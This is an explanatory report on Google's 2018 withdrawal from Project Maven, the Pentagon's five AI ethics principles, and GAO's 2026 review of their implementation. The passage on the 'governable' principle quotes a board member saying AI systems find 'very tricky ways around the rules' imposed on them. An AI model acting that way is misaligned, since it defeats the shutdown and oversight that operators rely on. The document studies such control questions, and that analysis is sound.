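# The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles and the Google protest against Project Maven

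## Project Maven and the protest that ended Google's part in it

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program that uses artificial intelligence to find and identify objects in imagery and video. It began in 2017 with drone footage, and Google was an early contractor. When Google's employees learned of the work in early 2018, thousands of them signed a letter asking the company to stop, about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The department then asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists that advises the Secretary of Defense, to propose ethics principles for military AI. The board proposed five in October 2019, and the department adopted them with slight changes in February 2020. The principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

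In 2026 Google's staff protested again, over an agreement that allowed the company's Gemini models to be used on classified Pentagon networks. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that management was not backing down.

### What Maven was for

Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to turn the department's "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence "at speed", starting with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State.

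The military had more cameras than people to watch the recordings. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven addressed this with computer vision. People label objects in stored footage, a neural network learns from the labels, and the trained network marks similar objects in new footage and alerts an analyst.

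Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the team, described the plan at a 2017 conference, which the Department of Defense covered in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Maven would begin with 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", but that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". He added that the department could build this only with commercial partners.

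### What Google supplied, and the quarrel over "non-offensive"

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 through the Virginia contractor ECS Federal, on terms that ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed. When Conger and Cameron broke the story in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, a Google spokesperson said the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free, publicly available machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. An internal timeline suggests closer involvement. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the technology, and Google's engineers kept refining the product with the military, including its user interface.

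Google called the work "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for a person to review. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. In their protest letter, employees accepted that her assurance ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications". They objected that Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it for those tasks after delivery.

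Academics argued more forcefully that Maven was linked to drone strikes in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They pointed to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because their observed behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing of anything they have done. They also predicted that commanders would come to trust the software's labels and reduce human review. Officials and others familiar with the program later told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that Maven's algorithms neither selected targets nor ordered strikes. Google's description of the software was therefore fair for 2018, but it did not address concerns about what the software contributed to or might become.

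### Eric Schmidt's double role

The DIB, which could recommend but not decide, had a chair with ties to Google. Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the board to bring Silicon Valley's methods to the Pentagon. On 2 March 2016, Reisinger (2016) reported in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation* that Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would lead it. Schmidt gave up the Alphabet chairmanship in December 2017 but stayed on the company's board until his term ended on 19 June 2019 (BloombergQuint, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Stepping Down From Alphabet Board*). He was also a technical adviser to the company until February 2020 (CBS News, *Eric Schmidt, Who Led Google to Dominance, Has Left Company*), and he chaired the DIB until September 2020 (Doubleday, 2020, *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon’s Defense Innovation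 Board*).

Schmidt was therefore an Alphabet director and the Pentagon's chief outside adviser on technology when Google signed the Maven contract, throughout the protest, and for most of the DIB's work on its ethics principles. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Milo Medin, a Google vice president, also sat on the DIB. According to minutes that Conger and Cameron quoted, board members had an "advisory role" on Maven. Neither Conger and Cameron nor The Intercept reported that Schmidt was involved in awarding the contract.

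### From disclosure to non-renewal

Word of the contract spread on an internal Google mailing list in late February 2018. Gizmodo published the story on 6 March. Google confirmed its part the same day to Vanian, who reported it in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (2018). Greene defended the project at a staff meeting and put its value at "only" $9 million.

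On 4 April the New York Times reported on a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. More than 3,100 employees had signed it by then, dozens of senior engineers among them, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The full text, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduced, opens with the sentence "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories made two demands:

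1. "Cancel this project immediately."
2. "Draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever "build warfare technology".

Their reasons were commercial as well as moral. Maven, they wrote, would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

Within days, Greene said at a town hall that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, according to Fortune (2018), which relied on the trade publication Defense One. She said she was sorry the company had signed the contract without them. Google also held debates with speakers for and against the project.

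The protest continued, and in mid-May Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. It also reported that nearly 4,000 employees had now signed the letter. Some of those resigning objected to AI in drone warfare. Others complained that executives had stopped listening, or had grievances unrelated to Maven, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. One told Gizmodo that leaving was "the strongest possible statement" available. Outside the company, more than 700 academics had signed the researchers' letter by 1 June, according to The Intercept, and 1,179 by 25 June.

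On Friday 1 June, Greene told her staff that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", as quoted in Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Google published its AI principles.

### What the letter won

Staff had asked Google to stop work on the project immediately, but Google promised only not to renew the contract. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts," and work went on for another nine months. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another firm, which he did not name, was taking over and would run some Maven workloads on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

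The protesters got a published policy, though a narrower one than they had asked for. In its principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google could still proceed with technologies in that last category if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

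"Warfare technology" covers much more than this. The principal purpose of software that sorts drone footage is analysis, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions come between labeling an object and firing a missile. A later manager could have read the text as permitting another project like Maven. For similar reasons, Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, a report for the Arms Control Association, doubted that the principles would keep Google out of such programs. Google also said explicitly that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It said it would consider whether it was selling general-purpose tools or custom solutions, a distinction that fits the 2019 handover. Nolan recounts that Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

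### Why management yielded

Greene told staff on 1 June that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Gizmodo reported her remarks, citing three people at the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* reproduced the passage. She added that Google had pursued the contract when it was actively seeking military work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018).

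Google held out for three months because of the money at stake. In emails that The Intercept published on 31 May, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team put the whole deal at $25–30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept took that as Google's future revenue, though her wording could also mean the budget of the entire program. Google also stood to gain from a larger contract. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification because of Maven, and Black called the faster certification "priceless".

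Google's executives had seen the danger to its reputation from the start. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues in the same exchange that the contract was "red meat to the media". Secrecy delayed the damage but made it worse, because staff learned of the project from each other and the press, and later read figures well above the $9 million Greene had given them. Greene's announcement came the morning after the emails were published. The timing suggests a link, but she blamed the backlash as a whole, and her reported words don't show how much the resignations mattered compared with the letters or the headlines.

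Yielding also did Google little harm in the short run. By waiting for the contract to expire, it broke no agreement, kept its $15 million and could still compete for JEDI. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Google withdrew its JEDI bid only in October, citing its new principles. Those principles may not have been the only reason, since in March Google had still lacked a cloud product for secret data, which Amazon and Microsoft both offered.

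### The case for doing the work

Supporters of the contract thought that refusing it was the ethically worse choice. Google said the technology was meant to save lives. That argument extends to civilians near a target, because a tired analyst can mistake a farmer's truck for a fighter's, and better identification before a strike should reduce such errors. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, told the Center for Public Integrity that if the best engineers declined, the department would pay less able people for "a far less capable product", with mistakes that could put young men and women in danger. The academics answered part of this by arguing that a more accurate image classifier will not correct the error when the military strikes people based on a behavioural pattern or classes every adult male as a militant. Their answer has less force when the rule for choosing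 targets is sound and the risk is misreading the video.

Lynch also argued that a refusal determines only who will build the military's AI, not whether the military will use it. More than a dozen large defence firms did offer to take over the work after Google's announcement. The employees had anticipated this argument in their letter, writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since Lynch was considering what would happen if Google left and the employees were considering what they would be party to if it stayed.

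General Joe Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had "a hard time" with companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market and then refused to work for the US military. Google had been experimenting with a censored search engine for China, which Pichai told Congress it had no plans to launch. Dunford was objecting to inconsistency, which Google could have resolved either by giving up on China or by returning to Maven. Brendan McCord, an architect of the Pentagon's AI strategy, argued for working with the military on the grounds that it keeps the peace, deters war and protects values that "came out of the enlightenment".

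The loss of Google caused alarm inside the Pentagon. An internal memo of 28 June 2018 read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," and warned that the Defense Department had to win "hearts and minds" among the experts it needed. The Defense Innovation Board's ethics review was part of the response.

### Maven without Google

The data-analysis company Palantir became Maven's main industry partner. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* relayed the news in December 2019, and Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* named Microsoft and Amazon as successors too. Poulson cautions against assuming a simple handover in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, because public records do not make clear what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing. Amazon already had some Maven workloads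 in 2017, according to Google's emails.

The program's flagship is now the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It combines feeds from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. CSIS reports that it drew on 179 sources at the military's Middle East command in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target. On the same screen, the user can select the target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. People still validate the labels and give the order. The system may not use any of Google's code, but the program has moved from sorting video towards directing strikes, as the 2018 protesters said it would.

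Lynch's fear of an inferior product looks mistaken. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the US military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS says was possible before. That figure measures speed. It doesn't show how many of those targets were correctly chosen, which is what supporters had promised the system would improve.

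In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a status that brings stable funding. By then every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven cost about $70 million in 2017. DoD has asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the system and a companion network for coordinating strikes.

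## The five principles: how they were written and what they require

On 11 July 2018, forty days after Google told its cloud staff that it would leave Maven, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for a set of AI principles. Brendan McCord, then head of machine learning at the department's Silicon Valley office, announced the request at a public board meeting in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, according to C4ISRNET's *For DIUx the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018).

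### How far Maven was the cause

Officials openly wanted to win back the technology industry. Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) described the project as "in part" a response to Maven. It quoted Josh Marcuse, the board's executive director, who expected a published list to address "a lot of the concerns that partners and potential partners have raised". Klare wrote in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) that the department's leaders knew they depended on Silicon Valley's talent and feared more resistance like Google's. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which then coordinated the department's AI work. When DoD adopted the principles, he said they were already helping to regain the industry's support, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

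The Defense Innovation Board gave other reasons for acting in *AI Principles*, a short report of October 2019, and in its much longer supporting document. China had committed to leading the world in AI by 2030, and Russia was testing AI systems in live combat. Norms for military AI were unsettled, and the board wanted them to reflect democratic values. The 2019 defence authorisation act had required a senior official to develop ethical policies for AI. DoD's once strong ties with universities and companies had "faltered over the last thirty years". The supporting document's list of reasons for acting now includes neither Google nor Maven.

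These reasons are not equally strong. The authorisation act became law in August 2018, a month after the board received its assignment, so it could reinforce the project but hardly have started it, although Congress was already considering the bill. Rivalry with China explains why the Pentagon was in a hurry to acquire AI better than it explains why it wanted ethics principles that summer. Google's departure was the most public sign of the weakened ties.

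The department had a reason for wanting the principles that was unrelated to recruiting. Its main policy in this area, Directive 3000.09 of 2012, covered autonomy in weapons but not software that helps people make decisions, such as Maven. Marcuse also said that the request came from inside the department, particularly from Dana Deasy, its chief information officer. Maven probably determined when the Pentagon asked for the principles and whom it hoped to persuade, but the department would have needed to fill the gap in its policy anyway.

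### Fifteen months of drafting

Schmidt gave the job to the board's science and technology subcommittee, whose members wrote the supporting document with Heather Roff, an outside researcher. They held three closed expert sessions in early 2019, at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and public listening sessions at the last two. The board cancelled a public session at Harvard because it had to announce such meetings in the Federal Register, whose office had closed during the federal government shutdown.

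A working group inside DoD, drawn from about 25 organisations and joined by officials from partner countries, met 13 times. The board also tested the principles against realistic scenarios and current intelligence about AI in warfare, using a classified "red team" session and a table-top exercise. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinised the draft, and their comments helped the board word it "without compromising mission effectiveness".

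A broad range of people attended the board's expert sessions, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, a policy adviser from the Red Cross and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Fei-Fei Li, who had warned her Google colleagues about publicity over Maven, also attended. Board member Michael McQuade, who presented the principles, said the board had even heard from "people who believe there is no ethical use of AI", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result.

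The supporting document gives the length of the process as 12 months, while the short report gives 15. The July 2018 request came 15 months before the vote. According to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018), the board did not move to formalise its review until 10 October 2018, just over 12 months before the vote. The two documents most likely count from these different starting points, though the dates are the only evidence for this.

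The board had cut 25 draft principles to five by the time it voted at Georgetown on 31 October 2019, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. Members argued mainly about the last one, "governable". The draft required an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that misbehaved, but left open who or what would trigger the shutdown. Danny Hillis, a board member who had built AI systems, said the systems found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them" and wanted a reliable off switch.

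The difficulty was that a system slow enough for a person to interrupt may be too slow to be useful, as Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* explained. The board settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members, five of them on the phone, and record a vote with all in favour. "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy," Schmidt said, as quoted in FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*.

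### What the board wanted engineers and commanders to do

The board intended the principles for combat and non-combat systems alike, and warned that in some contexts one might override another.

The "responsible" principle requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain answerable for AI systems, because software has no legal or moral standing. The board divided responsibility into three layers. Those who design, buy and test a system answer for that work. Commanders and operators answer for how they use it in combat. After the fighting, the military can hold individuals to account, and the United States can be held responsible as a state under international law. Commanders must therefore understand a system's behaviour well enough to make an informed decision to use it. Engineers should also build in ways to stop an escalation. The board's model was the stock-exchange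 circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices hit a set limit. A military version might cap the force a system may use or require several authorisations.

The board chose "equitable" over "fair" because DoD does not want fair fights. It expected this principle to matter most outside combat, for example in promotions, where a model trained on past records may repeat past discrimination. Engineers would have to check where their data came from and whether the results were unjustly skewed, and staff would need a way to dispute a model's evaluation of them. For combat, the board wrote that systems should be "appropriately biased" towards finding enemy combatants and sparing civilians.

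Traceability largely means record-keeping. The board recommended "datasheets", on which the makers of a dataset note how and when they collected it, how they labelled it and what it is suitable for. Once a system was in service, DoD would log who used it and for what purpose, and could test it with hypothetical cases to see whether its behaviour had changed. Software written for one unit's project can easily end up in another's, and Roff said in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* (2019) that an audit should also cover whether models are "being used for something else".

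A "reliable" system has an explicit domain of use, meaning the tasks and conditions its makers intended it for. DoD must test its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as it is in service. Defense One expected this to be the hardest principle to meet. Traditional tests are inadequate for a system that keeps learning, and the board conceded that fully testing several interacting AI systems "may in fact be impossible". The board suggested requiring more assurance when the stakes are higher, and the most assurance for systems on which lives depend.

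The "governable" principle requires engineers to work out how a system could fail, build it to detect when it is operating outside its domain of use, and give it a safe way to stop or hand over to a person. Milo Medin, the Google vice president on the board, compared this to the ordinary computing practice of having separate hardware supervise the software and block forbidden actions.

The board did not require a complete off switch in every system. The military already has weapons that it cannot recall after a certain point, and the board thought that a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". But it wrote that DoD should not use a system whose full deployment might lead to unintended harm. This is about as close as the board came to a prohibition, and it covers systems that behave badly, whatever their purpose.

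### The 12 recommendations

Five of the board's 12 recommendations concern institutions. DoD should:

- issue the principles through official channels
- set up a steering committee under the deputy secretary
- classify its uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk
- have the JAIC assess how well the department carries out the principles
- hold an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness.

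Two more recommendations concern people: DoD should develop AI engineering as a discipline and train staff of every rank. The remaining five cover research and testing. The board wanted work on AI's effects on deterrence and escalation, on reproducible results, on reliability benchmarks and on better test methods, as well as a university research project on AI safety.

Brookings considered the risk classification one of the most consequential of these, because it would speed up mature, low-risk tools and hold back immature ones that could do serious harm. The proposed review was weaker because the JAIC's director was also responsible for coordinating AI development, so the same office would promote the technology and judge its ethics. *Kantian terminators*, an academic commentary, objected that the process included no "independent ethical assessment".

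### What changed on adoption

Defense Secretary Mark Esper approved the principles in February 2020, and Deasy and Shanahan presented them on the 24th. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the official list "just about identical" to the board's. The five names are the same, but every principle is worded differently from the board's version in the adopted text, as reproduced in *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* (Lopez, 2020).

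| Principle | DIB text, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should" exercise judgment; responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DOD personnel will" exercise judgment "and care"; responsible for "development, deployment and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" in "combat or non-combat" systems that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
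| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the technology | "relevant personnel" understand the technology |
| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" to be "tested and assured" | "safety, security and effectiveness" to be "subject to testing and assurance" |
| Governable | avoid "harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shutdown; "escalatory or other behavior" | avoid "unintended consequences"; "ability to disengage or deactivate"; "unintended behavior" |

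Some of the edits strengthen the text. "Should" became "will" throughout, and "relevant personnel" can include the commanders and operators who rely on a system as well as its engineers. Removing "combat or non-combat" made little difference because DoD announced that the principles apply to both.

Other edits weaken the principles. Without "outcomes", personnel are responsible for developing and using a system but not expressly for the results, although military law still applies to them. "Minimize" is a lower standard than "avoid". Deleting the reference to harm to persons extends the bias principle to any unintended bias but removes the reason for concern. Robustness usually means working under unexpected or hostile conditions, while an effective system may work only in ordinary ones. A system can also be "subject to testing" without having passed.

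The change to "governable" largely undid the amendment the board had made at its meeting. The adopted text permits both human and automatic shutdown, as the earlier draft did, but it no longer implies that a system too fast for human control needs an automatic cut-off. The word "escalatory" also disappeared. Klare had singled out this principle as a concern of arms-control advocates, because it bears on whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation in a nuclear crisis.

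### Applying the principles to Maven

If the adopted text had been in force in early 2018, when Google was working on Maven, the "responsible" principle would have required DoD to establish who decided that the software was accurate enough to use, and to teach analysts its typical mistakes. The "equitable" principle would have required comparing error rates across regions and groups of people, because a network trained on footage of fighters in one place may mistake farmers for fighters in another.

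Traceability would have required the team to record where the footage came from, who labelled it and who later used the trained network. Reliability would have required the team to restrict the software to the cameras, terrain and object classes on which it had been tested, and to retest it before using it in a new war. To be governable, the software would have needed to detect footage unlike its training data and let analysts switch off the labels and watch the footage without them.

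Those steps would have addressed part of the academics' fear that commanders would trust the labels too much. The employees worried that the military could put the software to other uses after delivery. Traceability would have let auditors see such a change, but the principles would not have prevented it, because DoD could have defined the new use, tested the software for it and gone ahead.

Google could therefore have built Maven in compliance with all five principles. They govern how DoD develops and uses AI, while the protesters were asking whether Google should build this technology for the military at all. Even software that selected targets could comply if personnel exercised "appropriate" judgment. The principles also give a contractor's engineers no right to learn how DoD uses their work. Defense One wrote that the list should "in theory" relieve some of programmers' concerns about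 working with the department. It might reassure engineers who feared careless use, but it doesn't address the objection that Google should stay out of war.

### Criticism of the wording

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, had attended one of the board's expert sessions. After the adoption, she told the Associated Press she worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and that the word "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations". Shanahan said the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers.

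The board had defended the word "appropriate" at greater length. It took the word from Directive 3000.09 and quoted a 2016 statement by American diplomats, who argued that the right level of human judgment depends on factors such as the weapon's function and how close civilians are. That is a good reason not to impose one rule on every system, but it does not explain why DoD could not set minimum standards for particular situations, such as strikes near civilians.

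Arms-control advocates wanted limits on the weapons themselves, and some people who commented on the board's work favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The board referred readers to an appendix on the law of war. Its members said the principles were meant only for questions that existing rules might not cover, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). The law of war already prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, and Brookings stressed that AI weapons are not exempt.

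The law of war requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available, so a commander who reasonably relies on a false label may kill civilians without breaking it. The principles add to that law by requiring the software to be tested and traceable, which should improve the information commanders rely on. But neither the principles nor the law, as the board described it, rules out autonomous weapons, so this defence of the principles does not answer those who want a ban.

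Adoption turned the board's non-binding proposal into department policy, but DoD itself is responsible for applying it. Defense One acknowledged this and still rated the DIB text above most companies' AI principles, which it likened to marketing statements. The comparison is fair on engineering, since few companies had committed to traceability or to controls on sharing tools internally. Google's list had loopholes but, unlike DoD's, it named things the company would not build.

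Morgan Dwyer raised a practical objection in CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*. In an earlier study of military software, the same board had urged DoD to maximise speed and to replace strict requirements with lists of desired features. Dwyer asked whether the ethics principles would be strict requirements or desired features. If they are only desired features, a program manager can trade them away to meet a deadline. Dwyer also asked who in the department would have the authority to settle such trade-offs, a question the adopted text leaves open.

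## Whether the principles were carried out and rebuilt trust

DoD set up a program to apply the principles in May 2021, fifteen months after adopting them. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, called it Responsible AI and gave it six priorities, or "tenets":

- governance, meaning clear oversight and lines of responsibility
- warfighter trust, built through training and testing
- attention to risk throughout a product's life, from design and purchase to use
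- checks on AI in the formal process for deciding what the military needs
- cooperation with industry, universities and allies
- a workforce that understands AI.

In June 2022 the department published the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which split the tenets into 64 tasks called lines of effort. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), successor to the JAIC, would write the guidance. The armed services and defence agencies, which DoD calls components, would carry it out and find the staff and resources themselves. Dwyer had asked who would settle trade-offs between ethics and deadlines, and under this plan the organisation that wanted the system would often do so.

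### How much of the plan DoD carried out

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, began examining the program in September 2024. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers both the central office and the components. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) highlighted the main figure, which was that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026.

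DoD had therefore finished 35 of the 64 tasks in almost four years. The count weights every task equally, but some were far easier than others. Naming a Responsible AI lead, one of the first tasks the components completed, takes much less work than developing a test for software that keeps learning. The 29 unfinished tasks could make up a larger share of the work than their number implies.

The program was also short of staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 DoD had moved the CDAO from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Defense Innovation Board had wanted an AI steering committee at the deputy secretary's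 level.

Pentagon components were supposed to share methods and solve common problems through the Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that the council could have helped with difficulties they had during those months. The Joint Staff struggled to coordinate its tasks under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council is meeting again but has no charter that defines roles or sets how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

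GAO recommended that DoD write the charter and deal with the staffing problem. The department agreed to both by email.

### Ten projects under the new rules

GAO also wanted to know what happened inside individual projects. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025 it surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, software that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the results:

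- All ten components had taken at least one step on governance. Nine had created oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.
- Six had identified the project's operational risks, and four had not.
- Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment. Three did not know.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.

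Components set up committees faster than they did the engineering work the principles require. The "reliable" principle calls for testing throughout a system's life, so it is a bad sign that three respondents could not say whether anyone would watch their system's outputs. Some of these projects may have been at an early stage, which would make the gaps less serious.

GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common such gaps are across the department. DoD had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials believed the real number was higher. The respondents were also describing their own organisations' work, which gave them a reason to present it favourably.

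Two written answers describe problems that more CDAO staff alone would not fix. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force said contractors disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. That makes traceability difficult, because DoD cannot audit what a supplier keeps secret unless the contract gives it access.

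Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that the military should treat responsible AI as the same thing as "operationally effective AI", since testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. The 2022 plan likewise assumed that soldiers adopt tools faster when they trust them. If that is right, the unfinished work will eventually slow the department down, but managers with deadlines this year have little reason to prioritize it.

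### Responsible AI after January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first. He wanted an "AI first" military on a wartime footing. The strategy also gave Responsible AI a new emphasis on using models that were, in GAO's summary, "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It made model "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI. Hegseth also told procurement officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days, which let the military use a company's AI for any lawful purpose even if the company's own usage policy forbids it.

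Before the 2026 strategy, Responsible AI dealt with what DoD must do before and while it uses a system. The strategy added a rule about what suppliers may forbid. This rule doesn't formally conflict with the five principles, because none of them gives a company a say in how the military uses its product. But without the company's limits, the remaining safeguards are the law and DoD's own checks, and GAO found that seven of the ten posts in the office responsible for those checks were vacant.

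The five principles remain in force. GAO's October 2026 report defines Responsible AI as the approach that implements them and describes the CDAO as leading on them. The more detailed guidance may change, because Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy. President Trump signed a separate memorandum in June 2026 asking national security agencies for AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Those aims overlap with the "reliable", "governable" and "responsible" principles.

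By late November 2026 the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its redesigned website named only two officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. The head of the office had said that its existing programs would continue without interruption. The department may know who answers for Maven, as the "responsible" principle requires, but the outsiders whom the principles were partly meant to reassure cannot check.

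### What AI workers thought of military work

Google's management and staff disagreed over Project Maven in 2018, so a company's willingness to sign a contract is weak evidence of whether its engineers trust the Pentagon. Three surveys polled technical workers directly.

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) of CSET surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on DoD-funded AI projects. Roughly three-quarters were positive or neutral, and roughly a quarter were negative. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than battlefield ones.

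For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 6% for military logistics. Respondents also had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest. They answered in autumn 2019, just before the Defense Innovation Board voted on its principles.

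For *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND team led by James Ryseff asked software engineers at Silicon Valley companies, graduates of top computer science departments and employees of defence contractors how comfortable they were with possible military uses of AI. The Silicon Valley engineers accepted many of these uses but were less comfortable than the contractors' employees when AI contributed to lethal force. The team concluded that there was no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

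All three surveys found that attitudes depended heavily on what the AI would be used for. This counts against the idea that the principles could win engineers over, because they rule out almost no uses. Even engineers who worried only about careless deployment would need to see DoD carry out the testing the principles call for.

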